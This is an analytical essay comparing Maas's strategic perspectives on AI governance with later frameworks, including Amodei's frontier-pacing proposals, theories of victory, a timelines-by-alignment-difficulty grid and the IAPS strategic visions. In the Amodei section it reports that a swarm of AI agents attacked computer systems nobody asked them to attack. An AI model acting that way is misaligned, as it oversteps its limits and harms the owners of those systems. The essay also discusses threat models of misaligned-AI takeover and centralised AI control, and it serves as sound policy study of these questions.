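Maas left the Partisan, Coalitional, System-changing, Skeptical and Prioritarian perspectives out of the rule. He thought his background in governance and international law probably inclined him towards regulation, especially multilateral regulation, which he associated with the Coalitional perspective. He thought it also inclined him against purely technical approaches, unilateral action and attempts to break with existing systems. That would help to explain why he left out Partisan and System-changing. But his background would not explain why he left out Coalitional, which he was inclined to like, or why he included both Engineering perspectives, which he was inclined to dislike. He later added that he had probably been more explicit than he intended.

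### Sorting Amodei's proposals

Two essays by Dario Amodei of Anthropic show how someone with great influence combines the perspectives in practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little from the models of that time. Amodei compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had since changed his mind because AI was advancing much faster by helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Maas's reader had wanted this sort of mind-changing evidence for each perspective.

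*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law for frontier AI and described steps that Anthropic had already taken. The classification of these measures below is an inference that neither Amodei nor Maas has made.

| Measure | Nearest perspective | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Law: companies assess risks whenever they begin training or internally using a new frontier model, and disclose serious incidents | Path-setting | It covers today's models and makes scrutiny before release normal |
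| Law: outside experts test models, and the government may block a release or a training run | Anticipatory | The blocking power matters most for systems more dangerous than today's |
| Law: independent evaluators work inside companies with roughly employee-like access | Environment-shaping | Others can check whether companies keep their promises |
| Law: companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve its successors, and an agency may lengthen the wait | Containing and Adaptation-enabling | It causes delay, and officials can revise it |
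| Law: companies may not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Anticipatory | Legislators write it for abilities that models may not yet have |
| Tighter limits on China's access to chips | Partisan | They protect the lead of democratic countries |
| Anthropic: a 14-day wait of the same kind | Containing | It causes a small delay |
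| Anthropic: a delay of at least six weeks to the next model, and more staff on safety | Prosaic Engineering | The company improves alignment and security on systems it already knows how to build |

Amodei's programme therefore draws on seven perspectives, which supports the reader who identified with ten of them. Some placements are debatable. For example, the boundary between Path-setting and Anticipatory depends on a gap between present AI and transformative AI. In 2022 legislators could write rules for one or the other, but a rule for the strongest models of late 2026 may have to cover both.

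The Partisan entry is the most contentious, because Amodei rejects a similar description of his own company. By a "Race to the Top" he means that Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes other companies to copy them. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. On this account Anthropic is closer to Prosaic Engineering, whose supporters also want good methods to spread. But Amodei admits that the approach works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and so draws its rivals into both races.

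Competition also limits how much delay Amodei is willing to impose on his own company. He recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributed the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace and satisfy investors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law binding all American companies would ease this problem, though Chinese developers could still catch up. Someone can pursue Partisan and Containing aims together, but each week of delay shortens the lead.

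Amodei's policy on China contains a similar tension. He wants the United States to seek cooperation on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is evidence that rivals can cooperate a little while one restricts the other's access to chips. It is weak evidence that they can cooperate on anything more ambitious, since neither country has to give up an advantage to report an incident.

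The labels also don't show how much difference a measure would make. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how long the measures would postpone the full automation of AI research by AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and commented on Maas's draft in 2022. His median estimate was about two months for the 60-to-90-day legal wait and about two weeks for Anthropic's version, if the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. He estimated that delaying the next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The figures come from wide distributions, and the one for the legal wait generously assumes that every small improvement to a model triggers it. They still suggest that "Containing" describes a measure poorly unless its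 size is also given, because the label covers both a two-week wait and a permanent ban.

Amodei's reasoning is close to Maas's rule. He thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human help, and that companies can build AI safely. This corresponds to short timelines with reasonable odds of alignment, for which Maas recommended Anticipatory measures and Pivotal Engineering. Amodei proposes many Anticipatory measures but no pivotal act. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This resembles Maas's switch to Containing, except that one company would be acting alone.

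His critics disagree with him mainly about the facts. Lifland thinks that researchers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and that America's lead over China is far too short to allow this. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Unlike Maas's rule, this plan depends on what another government is willing to do.

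## How does it compare with other maps of AI strategy?

Maas sorted clusters of belief and action. Later researchers who mapped AI strategy mostly sorted other things, such as good outcomes, plans for governments or possible futures. Some borrowed his terms, but they generally made their own lists.

### What later writers took from Maas

Maas soon gave the list less prominence in his own work. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* renames the strategic perspective a "strategic approach" and includes it as one concept in a large survey of terminology, which covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone.

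His literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, follows the three orders of work more closely, with one part each on problems, options and proposals. In 2022 Maas had placed the comparison of perspectives in the third order, but the review's third part covers policy priorities, rules of thumb for good regulation and concrete proposals, from licensing to international research hubs. Organising it this way is more practical for a literature review. A paper on export controls, for example, may interest both a Partisan and a supporter of Containing, so a review organised by perspective would have to list it twice.

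In a 2024 post on scenario planning for the research group Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke credited Maas with the term "strategic parameters" and quoted the definition from the 2023 report. But he cited Muehlhauser on strategic clarity and two other publications on theories of victory, and he did not use the fifteen perspectives.

In 2023, a forum writer who was collecting lists of things that governments and AI companies could do about AI pointed readers to Maas's perspectives as an example of useful frames. The writer thought a frame makes some aspects of a situation easier to notice and can help whether or not it is true. The writer also listed Maas's post under "theories of victory", although for Maas a theory of victory is only one of a perspective's four parts.

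Newcomers may now learn the subject without encountering Maas's list. The *Visions of Victory* unit of a BlueDot AI course assigns *Radical Optionality* and a later map with nine "strategic visions", with Katzke's work on theories of victory as optional reading, but includes nothing by Maas. One course is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the rest. Maas's vocabulary was probably adopted more widely than his perspectives because he published full definitions of his terms, while the perspectives remained slogans. Scenario planners can use the definitions straight away, but have to guess most of the assumptions behind the slogans.

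### From parameters to scenarios

Katzke built scenarios by combining particular values of strategic parameters. For example, one parameter could be when AGI arrives (in about five years, in about twenty, or not in any period worth planning for), and another could be how hard it is to make AGI safe (easy, intermediate or hard). Together these give nine scenarios, and a strategist can think through each.

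The number of combinations grows quickly with each added parameter. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law as AI develops, used four parameters with three values each and one with six. These allow 486 combinations, so they assessed the parameters mostly one at a time. Katzke pointed out that this can miss effects that appear only when parameters are combined. For example, someone may generally prefer a later AGI to an earlier one, but prefer an earlier one if alignment turns out to be easy.

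Kilian and colleagues went further, with 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computational method to reduce the answers to four scenarios that represented clusters of forecasts.

Each of Maas's perspectives is also a cluster of views that tend to go together, but he formed the clusters by judgement. They include what people want to do, which a survey of forecasts leaves out, but nobody can rerun his clustering to check the result. Katzke warned that the four computed scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts who supplied the forecasts. The same caution applies to Maas's list, because the fact that many people hold a perspective is no evidence that its assumptions are true.

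### Good endings

Other maps start from the outcome. In *What success looks like* (2022), which Convergence Analysis summarises, Hobbhahn and colleagues described six ways in which the transition to TAI could go well:

1. Alignment proves much easier than expected.
2. Many technical and governance measures work in combination.
3. A serious accident leads to strict regulation.
4. The first TAI happens to be aligned, and its operators use it to solve alignment for later systems.
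5. The United States and China establish international rules together.
6. Governments take over development, and one of them has a clear enough lead to invest in safety.

Katzke called the first of these more a hope than a plan of action, and the fourth also depends on luck. Maas's list excludes luck because a perspective must include things to do. It also excludes the accident. Nobody could responsibly aim for one, but people can prepare to use the political opening that follows, and a Network-builder's crunch time might begin with one.

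Räuker and Aird's five theories of victory, which Katzke also summarised, are closer to Maas's taxonomy. In one, a single laboratory builds a minimal aligned AGI and uses it to end the period of acute danger, nearly the same plan as Pivotal Engineering. In another, humanity tries many ways of reducing risk, keeps its institutions adaptable and "muddles through". This resembles the portfolio that Maas preferred by default.

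Katzke and Justin Bullock (a different Bullock from the co-author of *Radical Optionality*) set a stricter standard in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), also for Convergence Analysis. They define a theory of victory as an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. In the endgame, existential risk from AI must be negligible and stay that way for hundreds or thousands of years, without locking humanity into a bad or mediocre future. The strategy must be plausible and actionable. The standard is high because small risks accumulate. A 1% annual chance of catastrophe becomes about a 63% chance over a century. By this standard, nuclear deterrence does not count as a victory, because it works only while the leaders of nuclear powers act rationally.

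Katzke and Bullock discussed three candidates and did not choose between them:

- *An AI moratorium.* States agree to prevent development beyond a certain threshold indefinitely. They would have to coordinate to an unprecedented degree and keep tight control of computing power.
- *An "AI Leviathan".* A single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, has the power to enforce safety. Whoever moves first could set it up alone, or several parties could do so by agreement. A mistake in its design could be permanent.
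- *Defensive acceleration.* Developers advance protective uses of AI faster than dangerous ones, and keep them ahead. Companies may have little incentive to do this, and it is hard to predict which uses a new technology will have.

With an endgame in mind, one can ask when the danger would be over, a question Maas's slogans leave open. For example, a Path-setter can explain why a testing rule for medical software is a good precedent without saying what the last rule in the series would look like. Katzke and Bullock also argued that working towards one outcome is easier than avoiding many, and compared this to a chess beginner learning a standard arrangement of pieces instead of memorising every trap.

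The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because chess players agree on what winning is. People agree much more readily on which futures would be disasters than on which would be good. Katzke and Bullock partly avoided this problem by asking only for a secure future in which humanity can still choose. But many people would consider an AI Leviathan or a permanent ban a disaster in itself, so they may not agree even on that modest goal.

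Their approach to acting under uncertainty was close to Maas's. They thought a robust theory of victory would probably be a set of conditional instructions, with a different endgame for different circumstances. If no theory is a clear favourite, they suggested preferring measures that serve several theories, such as public awareness and stronger AI governance organisations. But if few such measures exist, they would consider going "all in" on one theory or a few compatible ones. Maas gave no such advice for that case.

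### Three strategies on a grid

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, SammyDMartin (a forum username), Bullock and Katzke (2024) compared three plans that they thought lay behind most work in the field. These plans are more concrete than theories of victory because they concern what the field should ask governments and leading AI companies to do over the next few years.

- *Cooperative Development:* National and international rules help trustworthy developers keep a lead, which they use to build defensive technologies and spread them widely. No single project dominates.
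- *Strategic Advantage:* The United States, alone or with allies, takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned TAI first.
- *Global Moratorium:* States restrict large training runs and advanced chips worldwide, and resume development once better safeguards exist.

The authors then asked how two strategic parameters, timelines and alignment difficulty, affect the choice. For timelines, they defined TAI as a system that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. People could recognise such a system much sooner than TAI in Maas's sense, which depends on effects across society. For alignment difficulty, they used a ten-point scale. At levels 1 to 3, current methods such as training on human feedback are enough, and at levels 4 to 7, experimental methods such as inspecting a model's internal workings are enough. At levels 8 to 10,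 alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

The table condenses the preferences in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*.

| Time until TAI | Alignment easy (1–3) | Moderate (4–7) | Very hard (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic Advantage, or Global Moratorium if the time is extremely short | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium |
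| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight, or Strategic Advantage around levels 5 and 6 | Global Moratorium, most clearly under 10 years |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |

Maas's conditional preference used the same two parameters and overlapped considerably with the view of SammyDMartin and colleagues. They all started from a gradual approach that leaves other options open, and turned to delay when TAI is near and alignment looks nearly hopeless.

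The later authors explained in more detail why the starting point matters. Governments that begin with Cooperative Development can tighten their rules into a moratorium, or take over their companies if cooperation fails. Strategic Advantage is much harder to reverse, because an arms race continues even after one side regrets it. Governments could lift a moratorium and return to cooperation, but AI might then advance very suddenly if chips had kept improving. A partly successful moratorium could be worse than none, since it might slow the most careful developers more than the others.

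The clearest disagreement is over what to do if alignment is very hard and timelines are long. Maas would switch to Containing whenever alignment is extremely unlikely to succeed, however far off TAI is. SammyDMartin and colleagues would stay with Cooperative Development, because researchers might find a safer kind of AI in the meantime and an early campaign for a moratorium could waste political capital. Some of this disagreement comes from wording. Maas referred to the chance of success, which already depends on how much time researchers have, while the ten-point scale measures the difficulty of the problem. Researchers might have almost no chance of solving a level 8 problem in three years but a reasonable chance in thirty. But level 10 includes the possibility that alignment is impossible. More time would not help in that case, so Maas's answer seems better, at least as the eventual aim.

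For short timelines and easy alignment, Maas recommended Anticipatory measures and Pivotal Engineering, while the later authors favoured Strategic Advantage. Under both recommendations, the first aligned system protects everyone from what others might build. But Strategic Advantage puts a government in charge of that system, and Maas left the Partisan perspective out of his rule.

They also differ on what to do if TAI is extremely close, for which the later authors, writing in December 2024, gave 2027 as an example. They preferred a moratorium in that case even if alignment was fairly easy, because society would have little time to prepare for misuse, instability or war. Maas's rule leads to Containing only when the prospects for alignment are poor, so the two give different advice to someone who expects alignment researchers to succeed but doesn't trust governments to prepare in time.

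Unlike Maas, SammyDMartin and colleagues covered moderate alignment difficulty, which they thought needed the most further work. For short timelines, however, they recommend either racing or stopping, depending on further assumptions, so a government that misjudged those assumptions would do the opposite of what it should.

A reader objected that the grid favours racing too easily. Since uncontrolled AI would be far worse than an unnecessary delay, even a modest chance that alignment is hard could justify a moratorium. Suppose that racing when alignment is very hard is ten times as bad as stopping when it is easy. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance of very hard alignment exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, so even someone who thinks alignment is probably easy could favour a moratorium. The argument weakens if a moratorium might become permanent and deprive humanity of the benefits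 of safe AI, or if states would break the agreement, though the grid assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle. The authors considered a moratorium the least likely of the three to be adopted.

Strategic Advantage also depends on the size of the leader's advantage, which neither the grid nor Maas's rule includes. In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh argued that dominance by one power could work if its lead is large enough, or AI is easy enough to control, that it has time to make its systems safe. It could also work if progress is so fast that a small initial lead soon becomes a large one. Lifland's view that America's lead over China is far too short for careful alignment work would rule out relying on a large lead. Very fast progress might still produce a winner, but the winning country would have less time to check what it has built.

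### Nine visions and the policies they share

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, separates three things that Maas combined in a perspective: "cruxes", strategic visions and policy objectives. Cruxes are uncertain facts, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states. A person's views on the cruxes help determine which of nine strategic visions they prefer, and that vision informs which policies they should support. The cruxes correspond roughly to Maas's assumptions, the visions to his theories of victory, and the policy objectives to his intermediate goals.

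According to BlueDot, the map places the visions on two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development. Delaney and colleagues also rated each vision for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power.

The ratings are subjective, but rating three dangers separately is better than making a single judgement about whether a plan is safe. If a government moved all advanced AI into one secure facility, misaligned systems might be easier to contain, but whoever ran the facility could also seize power more easily. Maas's table of optimism can show whether someone is hopeful or gloomy about governance as a whole, but not a trade-off between two ways governance could fail.

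The map also helps with Muehlhauser's original complaint that a funder could not tell which intermediate goals were useful. Delaney and colleagues found that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of the visions, while increasing America's lead over China is less valuable in visions that depend on a balance of power between states. A funder who is undecided between visions can therefore pay for cybersecurity now, but needs to settle some of the cruxes before paying to increase America's lead.

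However, counting the visions in which a policy helps is only a first check, because the visions are not equally likely and several may share a mistaken assumption. A policy that helps in eight visions could still do serious harm in the ninth, which may be the one that comes true.

A 2025 research agenda for AI governance researchers and the US national security community instead divided the possibilities into four scenarios: a coordinated global halt, a US national project, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which states deter one another from dangerous projects by threatening sabotage. The standoff is hard to place among Maas's perspectives. It could hold AI back as Containing does, but Maas's slogan for Containing calls for coordination, while states in a standoff would show restraint mainly because they fear sabotage.

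### Which perspectives have no counterpart

The table below matches Maas's perspectives with the theories of victory from Convergence Analysis, the three strategies, and the four scenarios from 2025. The matches are inferences, and many are only partial.

| Maas's perspective | Theories of victory | Three strategies | Four scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing | AI moratorium | Global Moratorium | Global halt |
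| Partisan | AI Leviathan, built by a first mover | Strategic Advantage | US national project |
| Pivotal Engineering | AI Leviathan, built by a first mover | Strategic Advantage, in part | US national project, in part |
| Coalitional | AI Leviathan, built by agreement | Cooperative Development, in part | None |
| Prosaic Engineering | Defensive acceleration, in part | Cooperative Development, in part | Light regulation, in part |
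| Environment-shaping | Defensive acceleration, in part | Cooperative Development, in part | None |
| Anticipatory, Path-setting | None | Cooperative Development | None |
| Adaptation-enabling | None | None | None |
| Exploratory, Network-building, System-changing, Skeptical, Prioritarian | None | None | None |

The perspectives in the last two rows are missing for different reasons. Exploratory and Network-building strategists have not yet chosen an outcome, and Adaptation-enabling describes a quality that institutions could have on the way to almost any outcome. Skeptics and Prioritarians would rather not choose an outcome at all. System-changers have one in mind, but it concerns society as a whole, while the other maps mostly start from existing states and companies.

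Some of the missing ideas appear elsewhere in the same works. Convergence Analysis recommends building up AI governance organisations, which a Network-builder would welcome, but treats this as a measure that supports several theories of victory. Katzke and Bullock raise the Prioritarian's concern as a caveat, noting that the best plan against AI risk may not be the best plan against existential risk overall, for instance because advanced AI could help to prevent pandemics.

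Sorting by outcome gives a funder three endings to compare instead of fifteen perspectives, and makes it easy to see that a permanent ban and an AI Leviathan cannot both be achieved. Its main drawback is that it doesn't describe the people in the field well, because many of them are doing research or training advisers precisely because they don't know which ending to aim for. It would also hide the disagreement between a Prioritarian and everyone else, which matters a great deal to a funder with one budget.

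Even Maas's wider list covers only part of the debate about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) sorts narratives, as Maas did in part, and compares those of people worried about existential risk, accelerationists who want AI to advance quickly, and critical scholars who focus on social harms. It argues that each narrative rests on its own assumptions about risk and can narrow the range of policies that governments consider. Most of Maas's perspectives belong to the existential-risk group. The critical scholars might fit in the Skeptical row, under the view that long-term effects should not take priority, but they would be unlikely to accept "wait and see" as a description of what they want. Accelerationists have no row, since a Partisan may want one developer to go faster, but for the sake of safety or good values, not because faster AI is better in itself.

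### A plan for 2040

A recent proposal is hard to place on any of these maps. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group accepted that people cannot prevent it altogether, and proposed slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

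The plan's delay resembles a Global Moratorium, but its spreading of power is closer to Cooperative Development, whose supporters want several projects so that none can dominate. The delay is not an AI moratorium in Katzke and Bullock's sense, because theirs has no end date. Under Maas's labels, the delay is Containing and the transparency is Environment-shaping, but spreading power has no obvious place. A Partisan wants one winner and a Coalitional strategist wants one joint programme, whereas this plan would increase the number of developers. The IAPS axis from centralised to distributed development captures that feature, but used alone, it would group the plan with proposals for many developers and no delay.
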